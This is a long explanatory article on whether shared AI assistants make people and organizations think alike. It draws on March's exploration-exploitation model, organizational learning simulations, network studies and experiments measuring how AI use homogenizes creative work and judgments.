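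| Advice | Modularity of 0.7 or less | Modularity of 1 | Variety compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Little benefit, harm at high use | Benefit that shrinks as use rises | Lower |
| Random from the top tenth | Little benefit, harm at high use | Benefit that lasts at higher use | Lower |
| Tailored, one change at a time | Substantial benefit | Smaller benefit, slightly below random advice | About equal or slightly higher at low use |

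Random advice works against premature convergence, because teams that ask in the same round may get different answers. It can't make an answer fit. On a less modular problem, it only varies which unsuitable solution each team receives. (One sentence in the 2026 paper likens random advice on such problems to tailored advice, which contradicts the paper's own results. In the earlier version, Fazelpour and colleagues likened it to uniform advice, and that is almost certainly what they meant.)

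Besides fitting the asker better than uniform advice does, tailored advice changes one choice instead of ten and can suggest something no team has tried. To find out which difference mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues built another system that copies all ten choices from an existing team, as the uniform system does, but picks the team whose choices would work best with the asker's other ten. This system did much better than the uniform one, so fit alone makes a large difference.

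On fully modular problems, tailored advice lost some of its advantage. One likely reason is that it always takes the biggest immediate improvement and so gets stuck on the nearest local peak, a combination of choices that no single change can improve. At a modularity of 1, each covered choice depends on all nine of the others, so changing any one draws a new value for the whole combination. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations then has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the ten that differ from it by one choice, so about 93 of them are local peaks.

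A system that could change up to two choices at once would get stuck less often. It would stop only at a combination that beats all 55 others within two changes, and only about 18 combinations do. In the simulation, a version that recommended the best two changes outperformed the one-change version. Its advantage over having no AI could grow as problems became more modular, partly because communities without AI did worse on those problems.

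The other likely reason is that people spend too much time on the half of the problem that the AI system covers. When the two halves are separate, nothing a team learns about the covered half helps with the other. Each round the team spends asking about the covered half or exploring it also leaves one less round for the half where it has no help.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested this by changing what the teams were good at. When about three-quarters of each team's expertise lay in the choices the system did not cover, tailored advice raised scores considerably more at every level of modularity, most of all on fully modular problems. Concentrating expertise on the covered choices gave worse results. A company would need to hire or retrain people to make this change, since the simulation changes what teams can do, not only where they direct their attention. If an assistant becomes good at diagnosing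 problems with seals, the company might gain more from engineers who understand how hospitals use and clean pumps than from more experts on seals.

### How much tailored advice can take

All three kinds of advice eventually became less useful as teams asked more often. An earlier simulation by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* gives more reason to worry about tailored advice. It also had twenty choices, but each depended on only five others, and the AI system covered just four of the twenty. The tailored system tried all sixteen combinations of those four and recommended the best one for whoever asked.

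When teams asked for advice in a quarter of the rounds in which they could have explored, the community with tailored advice outperformed the others. When teams asked in three-quarters of those rounds, that community led early but finished below the one without AI. Once the system had found a team's best combination of four choices, asking again didn't help until the team changed something else, and teams that kept asking seldom did. Frequent asking did help when each choice depended on ten others instead of five, which may partly explain why tailored advice held up better in the later simulation.

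At the high rate of use, the best result came from a community in which only half the teams had the tailored system. Those teams made quick progress at the start, and the others kept exploring after the advice had run out. O'Brien and colleagues assigned access at random, so no team had to be persuaded to go without it. Such a division would be hard to maintain in Zhong and colleagues' model, where people copy whoever is doing well.

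### What the tailored system has to know

The simulated tailored system has access to all twenty of a team's choices and to the exact change in score that any single step would produce, including steps nobody has taken. Fazelpour and colleagues call the design "demanding and highly idealized." They also tried a version that sometimes suggested a random change instead of the best one. It did slightly worse, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

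That version still had complete information about the team. In a real company, the hospital's cleaning method may not be in any record the assistant can read, and the engineer may not think to mention it because she doesn't know it matters. Someone would have to write down a great deal that people now know only from experience. Fazelpour and colleagues expect this to take a lot of work, and say tailored advice can't succeed without it.

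Many assistants already tailor their answers in a weaker sense, by remembering earlier conversations or using the tone a user prefers, but this doesn't ensure that the answer fits the pump. An assistant that adapts to what an engineer already believes could make her more confident in a mistake. The simulation can't show that danger because its teams have scores but no beliefs. Fazelpour and colleagues warn against reading their results as an endorsement of personalization.

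The case for tailored advice is therefore weaker than the case against uniform advice on tangled problems, because tailored advice succeeded with information that no real system has. Uniform advice failed on those problems even though every team could instantly spot unsuitable advice. Tailored advice should still beat uniform advice when an assistant knows the few facts about the asker that matter most, but the simulation doesn't show how few would be enough.

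### Judging whether a real task is modular

The values of 0.7 and 0.8 come from a simulation with twenty choices, and no company can calculate the modularity of its work to one decimal place. But companies can still use the definition to make some rough checks.

The most direct way to tell whether a choice is modular is to look at what happened when a solution used in one place was tried in another. If one seal did best in nearly every hospital, whatever else the hospitals did differently, the choice of seal is probably modular and one recommendation can serve them all. If the best seal varied from hospital to hospital, something other than the seal affects which one works best. Average results would hide this, since a seal can have the best average and still be wrong for a third of the hospitals.

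A company without such records could ask an experienced engineer how much she would need to know before answering the question herself. She could probably convert the units of a pressure reading without asking anything. Before explaining why a pump keeps stopping, she might want to know its age, how the staff clean it, which drugs run through it and who repaired it last. If the assistant answers without this information, it gives the same advice to everyone on a problem whose answer depends on how these details combine.

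Looking at what else people had to change the last time they changed this part of the work also helps show whether choices are linked. If a new seal meant rewriting the cleaning instructions and retraining nurses, the choices are linked even if different departments make them. Organization charts can be misleading because a company may have divided the work for reasons unrelated to the problem.

The answer can differ between two assistants used for the same task, because modularity here concerns the boundary between what the AI system covers and what it doesn't. An assistant that also handles cleaning could recommend a seal and a cleaning method together, so the link between them would no longer cross the boundary. As AI systems take on more of a job, fewer links may cross it, which would make unsuitable advice less common. Premature convergence would not become less common, since an assistant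 that recommended all twenty of the leader's choices would make everyone alike even faster.

Organizations can also make their work more modular. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that modularity often comes from shared standards, protocols and divisions of labor, and is seldom a fixed property of a problem. The medical-device company could design a seal that tolerates both steam and cold disinfectant, so that one recommendation would suit every hospital and each could keep its own cleaning method. If the company instead required all hospitals to use steam, one recommendation would still suit them all, but the company could no longer learn from any of them that another cleaning method worked better.

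## How much weight the simulations can bear

All four positions rely on models, and March's is the most influential. His central result is that an organization whose members quickly adopt its beliefs reaches agreement sooner and ends up knowing less. The case that AI assistants use up variety depends on this result, and the simulations with machine learners and research teams are attempts to find ways around it. Acemoglu and colleagues' model doesn't need it, because people in that model stop learning instead of becoming alike. Several researchers have rebuilt March's model and confirmed the result under his assumptions. But they found that fairly modest additions can remove or reverse it, and some of those additions make the model more like an ordinary company.

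### Rebuilding March's model

The clearest confirmation comes from Jo, who reduced the model to a single belief so that equations could replace the simulation. In an organization of 40 members, where half started with the correct belief and the code was equally likely to be right or wrong, long-run knowledge still fell as the socialization rate rose.

Mixing fast and slow learners also still helped. Suppose the code is wrong, two members are right, and the code has a 10 percent chance per period of learning from them. If both members have a socialization rate of 0.5, Jo's formula gives the code a 23 percent chance of ever getting the answer right. If one has a rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the chance is 53 percent, because the slow learner usually keeps the right answer long after the fast one has adopted the code's wrong one.

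Jo then added turnover. In the simplest version, the organization has one member, and in each period a newcomer with a random belief may replace that member. The table uses Jo's formulas to show how likely the member is to be right in the long run if the code starts out wrong and the member starts out right. The code learning rate is 0.27, as in the pump example.

| Socialization rate (p1) | Nobody leaves | 10 percent chance of replacement per period |
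|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 95% |

With turnover, fast learning eventually does better than slow learning. Sooner or later a newcomer who happens to be right corrects the code, and in this simplified model the code never becomes wrong again. After that, only recent arrivals are ever wrong, and fast learners among them catch up sooner. But fast learning delays that correction. Jo's equations imply that the code takes about 50 periods on average to get the answer right when the socialization rate is 0.9, and about 11 when it is 0.1.

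Rodan found a similar reversal in the full model, with fifty members and dozens of beliefs. In a stable world, slow socialization led to more knowledge when turnover was below about 0.3 percent per period, and fast socialization did when turnover was above 3 percent. In a changing world, the thresholds were about 0.1 and 10 percent.

A real company is hard to place because the model doesn't specify how long a period lasts. A company that loses 15 percent of its staff each year loses about 4 percent per period if a period is a quarter, which is above Rodan's upper line for a stable world. If a period is a month, it loses 1.3 percent, which is between the two lines.

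Rodan also let members experiment by sometimes replacing a belief with a random guess. When they could guess about anything, moderate experimentation raised the organization's knowledge, and slow socialization was no longer the better policy. In a changing world, only this unrestricted guessing kept the organization learning.

Guessing helped little when members could guess only on questions where the code had no position. With fast socialization in a stable world, this rule allowed only about one attempt in 150, because the code soon had a position on nearly everything. If the medical-device company let engineers try their own ideas only where an assistant had no answer, they would probably try very few.

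Chanda and colleagues found that the result also reverses, even without turnover, when members start with considerably fewer correct beliefs than March gave them. Slow learning preserves mistakes along with insights, so it helps only if members have enough insights to preserve. Organizations that started with moderate or good knowledge also ended up with more than twice as much knowledge as those that started with little. If engineers at the company know almost nothing about a new type of pump, the company probably loses little when they defer to a reasonably good assistant.

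The members in March's model learn only from the code, whereas real colleagues also talk to each other. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn from one another as well and gave each a location, so some colleagues were near and others far away. They also added tacit knowledge, which people can pass on in person but can't write down. They say their results "qualify and extend" March's conclusions. According to Chanda and colleagues, one qualification is that learning directly from distant colleagues adds no benefit if the code already carries knowledge between them.

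No manual can convey tacit knowledge, though. An engineer who asks an assistant instead of a colleague who has repaired dozens of pumps may learn everything the colleague could have written down, but she won't learn how a seal feels shortly before it fails.

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, removed the code. Their organization had 280 members, each with 100 beliefs and links to six others in a small subgroup. In every period, members identified which of their contacts were doing better than they were and, on each question, adopted the majority view among those contacts with a probability of 0.3. Fang and colleagues then replaced some of the links within subgroups with random links across the organization.

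The organization ended up knowing the most when about 10 percent of the links were random. As that share rose to 100 percent, the organization learned faster but ended up knowing less. March's result therefore held even when only the members' contacts changed and their learning rate stayed the same. But when the subgroups had almost no links between them, the organization learned most slowly and ended up knowing the least, because good ideas mostly stayed in the subgroups that had them.

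### E-mail, best-practice databases and groupware

Kane and Alavi asked much the same question about the office software of the early 2000s that people now ask about AI. In their simulated organization, members who used databases of best practice learned fast but soon stopped improving, while members who used e-mail learned more slowly and overtook them. Which of these tools an AI assistant resembles depends partly on how each one produced its effect.

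Every member could consult all ten groups' databases and tended to adopt the majority view among the databases that were more accurate than they were. Since everyone drew on the same ten sources, they learned much the same things. Even a little use of the databases greatly reduced variety, and further increases in use brought smaller and smaller benefits.

E-mail gave each member a personal network, mostly of people elsewhere in the organization with similar interests. This network was about as large as a face-to-face group, so e-mail connected people to different colleagues but not to more of them. E-mail conveys less than conversation does, which earlier researchers had considered a weakness. Kane and Alavi argue that incomplete messages can be an advantage over time because they keep people different. Some differences remained even after 80 rounds.

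Their explanation may not fully account for the result. It made little difference whether each message passed on a fifth of the sender's beliefs or half of them. The e-mail networks also crossed group boundaries, as the random links in Fang and colleagues' model did, and that may have helped as much as the incomplete messages.

Members who only talked face to face learned from nobody outside their own group. Their knowledge rose quickly and then leveled off, although the organization kept about as much variety as before. Most likely, people in each group came to agree with each other while the groups continued to disagree, and nobody could learn from that disagreement. When members did 10 percent of their learning through e-mail and another 10 percent through databases, knowledge rose almost as quickly at first and kept rising through round 20.

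The best combination of tools depended on how readily people conformed. In fast-learning organizations, e-mail was especially useful because it slowed the spread of beliefs. In slow-learning ones, e-mail could slow learning too much, and the best final results came from mostly face-to-face learning with some help from the other tools. If an AI assistant turns slow learners into fast ones, ordinary messages between colleagues may become more valuable to the company while people send fewer of them.

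Groupware is software for working together in a shared online space. The 2005 version of the study treated it as another means of communication, like e-mail, but in the 2007 journal version Kane and Alavi modeled it as a separate tool, drawing on published case studies of a single organization. They found that e-mail, databases and groupware each affected exploration and exploitation differently. The effects also varied with conditions inside and outside the organization and with the other tools in use, so none of the three was simply good or bad for exploration.

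An assistant that gives every engineer the official diagnosis works much like the databases. One that names a colleague who has seen the same fault works more like e-mail, and the company could have it do either. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated databases kept up with what members believed, which a vendor's model doesn't do unless somebody arranges it. The databases also contained nothing that members did not already believe, while an assistant can bring in outside knowledge. Kane and Alavi's results are good evidence about what happens when people share the same source, but not about whether an assistant's outside knowledge would make up for the lost variety.

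### The dispute over slower sharing

Jo points out that March's organization is a network in which each member is connected only to a hub, the code. An assistant that everyone consults is a similar hub. Researchers who simulate networks disagree about how often such efficient sharing does harm.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman made one of the best-known arguments for slower sharing. They used an NK landscape, a kind of problem in which the value of one choice depends on others. As Chanda and colleagues summarize Lazer and Friedman's findings, moderately connected networks did better than poorly or highly connected ones. On complex problems, networks that spread information more efficiently had better early results but worse later ones.

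Kevin Zollman (2010) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. In his model, scientists choose between two methods, such as two treatments, without knowing which works more often. They use whichever they think is better, share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their opinions. A method that nobody uses produces no new evidence. If the better treatment has a run of bad luck and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon the treatment and never discover the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists don't hear about the bad luck and keep using the treatment long enough to show that it works.

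*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tests this kind of model under different settings and finds that sparse networks do better only when the community is small, each scientist collects little evidence at a time, and the two methods are nearly equally good. Otherwise, well-connected communities are about as likely as sparse ones to find the better method, and they find it sooner.

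Some simple arithmetic shows why the gap between the methods matters. Suppose the old treatment is known to work half the time, and scientists try a better one on 100 patients. If the new treatment works 51 percent of the time, it will succeed in fewer than half of those patients about 38 percent of the time. If it works 60 percent of the time, that will happen only about 2 percent of the time. Fast sharing can mislead a community about a 51 percent treatment, but then each patient loses very little by getting the old one. (Across millions of patients, the loss would still be large.)

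This considerably weakens the case against AI assistants for questions a company can settle by counting results. If one seal clearly lasts longer than another, telling every engineer at once is unlikely to make them settle on the wrong one. It weakens the case less for problems like Lazer and Friedman's, where people stop looking because every small change to the current solution makes it worse. They already know how well that solution works, so more evidence about it wouldn't help.

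Chanda and colleagues describe another simulation, by Schilling and Fang (2014), in which members learn directly from one another and some members, the hubs, have far more connections than the rest. A moderate number of hubs produced better results than many or very few. The organization sometimes benefited when hubs distorted the information they passed on, probably because this kept members different from one another. An assistant that gives different engineers slightly different answers might have some of this effect, but the company would also get more wrong answers.

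### Experiments with people

Experiments with human groups have not settled whether slower sharing leads to better solutions. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best spot on a hidden landscape, presented as drilling for oil. Participants could see what the people they were connected to had found. Mason and Watts chose a landscape with a high peak that was hard to find, which should have favored slower sharing, but the networks that spread information faster did better.

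Mason and Watts attribute this to how people chose between copying and exploring, which depended partly on their network. Simulated members usually follow a fixed rule, such as copying anyone who is doing better. Real people can see that several others are already drilling in the same place and go somewhere else. If employees responded to an AI assistant this way, the simulations would exaggerate the loss of variety. But Mason and Watts' participants could see what others were doing, whereas an engineer using an assistant usually can't see that everyone else got the same answer.

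Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found the opposite in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*. Participants combined ingredients to make a virtual medicine, and the best medicines required combining the products of different lines of development. In fully connected groups, people saw an early success and followed it. Partially connected groups did better because they produced more diverse solutions, which they could later combine.

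A difference between the two tasks could explain the conflicting results. One person could find the best drilling spot alone, and everybody gained by hearing about it quickly. The best medicine required two lines of work, so the group had to keep both going until someone combined them. Both experiments were short games with small groups, and neither involved AI. Still, they suggest that fast sharing is less dangerous when a company needs to find one good answer than when it needs to combine partial answers that different people are still developing.

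### March's assumptions, one at a time

March assumed that members never observe reality. If engineers can see a repair fail, they can correct a shared mistake, which weakens the case against AI assistants. How much weaker the case becomes depends on how quickly and clearly mistakes show. An early failure can make people rely less on a machine, as it did in Bauer and colleagues' investment experiment. But a seal that fails after two years gives no early warning, and an engineer who replaces whatever part the assistant names may never find out what was wrong with the old one.

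Learning directly from results can even change the usual advice to explore more in a changing world. Chanda and colleagues describe a model by Posen and Levinthal (2012), in which a single decision-maker plays several slot machines with unknown odds and sees every result. An even split between exploring and exploiting worked best when the odds stayed the same, but the best mix shifted toward exploitation when they changed rapidly. This is probably because what the player learns by exploring goes out of date before the player can use it enough to justify the exploration. A company in a fast-moving market therefore can't assume that it needs to explore more than others, although it still needs a way to notice when its beliefs are out of date.

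The case is also weaker if membership isn't fixed, since fast socialization was the better policy in Rodan's simulation when turnover was high enough. But the best rate of turnover was about ten times as high when people conformed fast as when they conformed slowly. Jo found that as the world becomes less stable, the best rate also rises, and knowledge generally falls even at that rate. A company will also need more newcomers if those newcomers have used the same assistant at other firms. As a rough guide, if half of what recruits believe comes from that assistant, turnover of 4 percent per period brings in only as much independent belief as turnover of 2 percent would otherwise. That would move a company from above Rodan's 3 percent threshold to below it.

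March gave all beliefs equal weight and counted each one separately, which makes the remaining errors seem minor. Fang and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which beliefs come in blocks and a block is worth nothing unless every belief in it is right. The table shows how much this matters with blocks of five, if the wrong beliefs are scattered at random.

| Share of beliefs that are right | Payoff when beliefs count separately | Payoff when they count in blocks of five |
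|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |

If beliefs count in blocks of five, an organization that has 80 percent of them right gets nearly twice the payoff of one that has 70 percent right. So dropping the assumption that each belief counts separately usually strengthens the case against AI assistants, because the last few errors reduce the payoff more. An assistant's errors are probably not scattered at random, though. If they all concern a few unusual pumps, most blocks remain correct, and the company loses little more than it would if each belief counted separately. Counting beliefs in blocks might also change how much March's organizations learn, because the scores that identify the superior group would be different.

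March's model also assumes that the organization can identify members whose knowledge exceeds its code's. Rodan tested the effect of impairing this ability. The organization learned nothing when it chose whom to learn from purely by seniority or, even in a stable world, when it gave members' past scores as much weight as their current ones. In a changing world, its learning collapsed if it admitted people whose knowledge did not exceed the code's.

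Many real companies are probably closer to these impaired versions than to March's original. They have less to lose from an assistant that makes everyone agree, because they weren't learning much from disagreement anyway. The companies with the most to lose are those where an engineer who is right about the seal can get the manual changed. More companies might become like this if they also used the assistant to track which repairs held and whose diagnoses were right. This would help them recognize a correct minority view, provided some engineers still held one.

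## Whether people who use the same AI come to think alike

The simulations assume that people who learn from the same source become more alike. Experiments can test this by giving some people an AI assistant and comparing how much their answers vary with the variation among people working alone. Such an experiment might show that people's work becomes more alike, that their judgments do, or that they stay alike after the assistant is gone. Writers on the subject often treat these findings as interchangeable, but March's model is only about what people believe. Two engineers could file almost identical reports written by the same assistant and still disagree about the seal, and the company could still learn from whichever is right.

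### How much more alike people's work becomes

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) gives the broadest estimate so far, pooling 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. AI users' work was more alike by an average of 0.334 standard deviations, according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a shorter version of the same meta-analysis. With an effect of that size, if one AI-assisted piece and one unassisted piece were picked at random, the AI-assisted piece would be more similar to the rest of its own group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

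De Rooij and Biskjaer found that publication bias did not explain the effect, though journals' preference for striking results can inflate an average like this. An earlier meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *Generative AI and Creativity*, estimated a loss of diversity of 0.863 standard deviations. That estimate is based on only six results, so de Rooij and Biskjaer's smaller estimate deserves more weight.

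Studies report very different results. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan in which advertisements became 60 percent more similar when AI ghostwrote them and 32 percent more similar when it only reviewed them. But *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between groups while people were using AI.

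The size of the effect depends partly on the task. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation. It was weaker when they could answer almost anything, as when listing uses for a paperclip. This is a concern for workplaces, where most problems are defined. But these were all creative tasks. Engineers who diagnose a common fault probably give much the same answer without AI, so they have less variety to lose.

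### What a similarity score measures

Many of these studies measure likeness with embeddings. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine similarity of two vectors, A and B:

cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions matter. Two texts with the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (4, 3) and (−3, 4) would score 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers compare each text either with every other text or with the average of the rest.

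"The fault is a worn seal" and "the fault is not a worn seal" would probably get a high similarity score because they share a topic and nearly all their words, but in March's model they are opposite beliefs, coded 1 and −1. Two engineers who make the same diagnosis in very different words might get a lower score than two who contradict each other. A study that uses these scores could therefore report a large loss of variety where people still disagree, or miss a loss of disagreement because people phrase things differently.

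In large analyses of real writing, whether AI appears to make texts more alike depends on whether researchers compare style or ideas. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose nearly the reverse in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, that AI makes the surface of texts more varied while their ideas become more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. The second pattern would be worse for an organization that needs different ideas, and harder to notice.

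A similarity score also doesn't show whether the missing ideas were any good. If people's ideas vary more than AI's only because people have more bad ones, losing that variety would matter little. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) looked at human responses of kinds that AI rarely produces and found good thinking among them, so AI isn't leaving out only bad ideas.

### Better stories that resemble each other

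The best-known experiment on this subject is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its readers and whether it might become a published book.

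| What writers could ask for | Novelty compared with writing alone | Usefulness compared with writing alone | Increase in similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | 0.87 points |
| Up to five AI ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | 0.72 points |

The increases in similarity equal about a tenth of the range in scores among the stories people wrote alone, which was only 8.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI-assisted stories were also about 5 percent closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near the ideas they were given. Offering writers up to five ideas did not restore the variety, but all the ideas came from the same model.

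Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most from AI, and those who had scored high gained little. Doshi and Hauser compare their results to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. March's fast learners also did better individually while reducing the variety of ideas in their organization. The experiment shows the loss of variety, but it can't test March's claim that a group with less variety learns less, because the writers never learned from each other's stories.

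Doshi and Hauser did not pay people extra for creativity. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes itself as the first study to vary what people are rewarded for when they write with generative AI. Most of the other experiments therefore show what people do when they gain little by being different. A company looking for new products could reward employees for different ideas, but one that judges engineers by how quickly they finish a repair probably wouldn't.

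### Who comes up with the idea

People's work seems to converge mainly when AI supplies the ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared metaphors that people wrote with and without AI. The metaphors varied least among people who received AI-generated ideas. When people used AI only to refine and explain their own metaphors, the results were about as varied as those written without AI.

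Without AI, people in that experiment who wrote in a second language produced more varied metaphors than those who wrote in their first. This difference remained when AI refined their work but was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. An organization that hires people from different backgrounds and then gives them all the same starting idea may therefore lose much of the variety that makes newcomers useful in March's model.

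In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) varied how much of the work AI did. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. The similarity scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure how similar each story is to the average of the others in its group.

| Who did the work | Similarity of genres | Similarity of content |
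|---|---|---|
| Student alone, on the first day | 0.532 | 0.647 |
| Student planned the story, AI wrote it | 0.533 | 0.710 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.527 | 0.743 |
| AI did everything, student approved it | 0.592 | 0.779 |

Everyone wrote without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between the days. The comparison among the three AI groups is more reliable because Hosanagar and Ahn assigned students to them at random. When students planned their own stories, their genres stayed as varied as before, but the content still became more alike, perhaps because the same system wrote all the text.

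AI made the collection of stories more uniform, even though the stories it planned and wrote each combined more genres than the ones students wrote alone, about 4.1 compared with 3.5. A student who read only his own story might have concluded that AI had made it more adventurous. A manager who reviews reports one at a time could similarly miss that they had become more alike.

Some ways of using AI increase the variety of people's ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who developed product ideas with an assistant that asked them questions ended up with more varied ideas than they had started with, and more varied ideas than people whose assistant produced an idea in one go. In a follow-up study, people worked through several rounds with an assistant that led the process, and their ideas did not become more alike. These results suggest that convergence is not an unavoidable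 result of using the same model.

### Whether judgments and opinions converge

Earlier tools mostly helped people store or find information. Sourati (2026) argues that language models are different because they take part in reasoning and help people put their thoughts into words and justify them. If so, using the same model might make people's judgments, as well as their texts, more alike.

Evidence that AI advice can make people think alike predates chatbots. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI system's advice on questions with right answers. Individuals became more accurate, but their answers converged and they lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups that pooled their answers were far less effective with AI advice than without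 it.

A group can become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. Suppose eleven engineers each choose between two causes of a fault, and the company goes with the majority. Each engineer is right 70 percent of the time, an AI assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| How often engineers follow the assistant | Each engineer is right | The majority is right |
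|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 92% |
| Two times in three | 77% | 80% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

Engineers working without the assistant make different mistakes, so a majority vote usually corrects them. When the assistant is wrong, most of the engineers using it are wrong too. The example exaggerates the loss, since real engineers have studied the same manual and already share some mistakes. A company also loses the benefit of voting only if it was pooling answers before. If it sends one engineer and accepts her diagnosis, the assistant raises the accuracy of that diagnosis from 70 to at least 77 percent.

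Even slightly more similar errors can matter in a large group. If n people estimate a quantity and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Raising r from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces ten people's estimates from the equivalent of 6.9 independent ones to 5.3. For a thousand people, it reduces them from 19.6 to 9.9. This supports de Rooij and Biskjaer's view that an effect too subtle to notice in one case could be important when very many people use similar systems. (The correlation here is between errors, so their figure of 0.334 can't be put into the formula.)

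AI can also influence opinions, which have no agreed right answer, even when people only want help with writing. Particle News' *Study finds AI tools shift opinions* reports an experiment in *Science Advances* in which people echoed a model's positions after using an AI writing helper. Chayka (2025), in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, describes a Cornell study in which autocomplete, which suggests the next words as people type, made texts by American and Indian writers more similar. The *Science Advances* result comes closer to what March meant by a belief, since the Cornell result is about writing.

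But opinions can shift without becoming less varied. If everyone moves one point in the same direction on a ten-point scale, they disagree as much as before. On a yes-or-no question, the effect depends on where people started. Suppose half the engineers blame the seal and an assistant raises that share to 70 percent. Two engineers chosen at random would then disagree 42 percent of the time instead of 50. If the assistant raised the share from 30 to 50 percent, they would disagree more often. An assistant can therefore add variety for a while by favoring a minority view, but it will reduce variety if it repeats what most people already think.

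### After the AI is gone

If people think alike only while they are using the same AI, an organization could fairly easily get independent views by asking them to work without it. That would work less well if the similarity lasted after they stopped using it. De Rooij and Biskjaer found some evidence that it does last, but Dolan notes that this evidence comes from a small group of studies and remains tentative.

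In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, 460 people listed creative uses for everyday objects such as tires and bottles. Some saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, others saw seven strategies for thinking of uses, and the rest had no AI. After three rounds and a minute playing the video game Snake, everyone worked alone on a new object.

The ideas of people who had seen strategies were now more alike than those of people who had never had AI. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those without AI. The strategies all came from SCAMPER, a standard brainstorming technique, so people may simply have kept using the technique they had just learned. A human teacher who taught everyone the same technique might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this. The break lasted only one minute, so the result is also weak evidence of what happens over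 weeks.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest of these tests. Sixty-one college students did creative tasks every day for a week, and about half had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without it on the first and seventh days and again about a month later. The table shows the average similarity of their ideas for using everyday objects.

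| When | Students who never had ChatGPT | Students given ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no AI | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Day 7, no AI | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Day 30, no AI | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Liu, Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the likeness persisted, but the table also shows that most of it disappeared as soon as the students no longer had ChatGPT. On day 7, the groups did not differ on another measure, how widely the students' ideas were spread. The rise between day 7 and day 30 may reflect the objects used in the tests, because the day 30 test asked only about a sponge.

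Each group had about thirty students, so a few people with unusual ideas could also change the result considerably. The comparisons are not independent, because each student's ideas are compared with those of many others. A test that treats them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. The creativity scores of the students who used ChatGPT for five days returned to about the same level as everyone else's, so they gained no clear lasting benefit to offset any loss of variety.

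So there is good evidence that people's work becomes more alike while they use AI, but much weaker evidence that it stays alike after they stop. Neither experiment followed people who used an assistant every working day for years, as many employees may now do.

### Whether using a different model helps

If AI models gave different answers from one another, companies could preserve variety by buying from several vendors. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett tested how much the models differ by giving 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity. One test, described in PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, was to name ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible. On most tests, an individual model did at least as well as the average person. But according to Dolan, the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's on every test.

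*Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study led by Liwei Jiang, found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. The public broadcaster KQED reports that when models were asked for a metaphor for time, nearly all of them, including several developed in China, chose a river. In stories about a toad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, kept naming the hero Ziggy or Pip.

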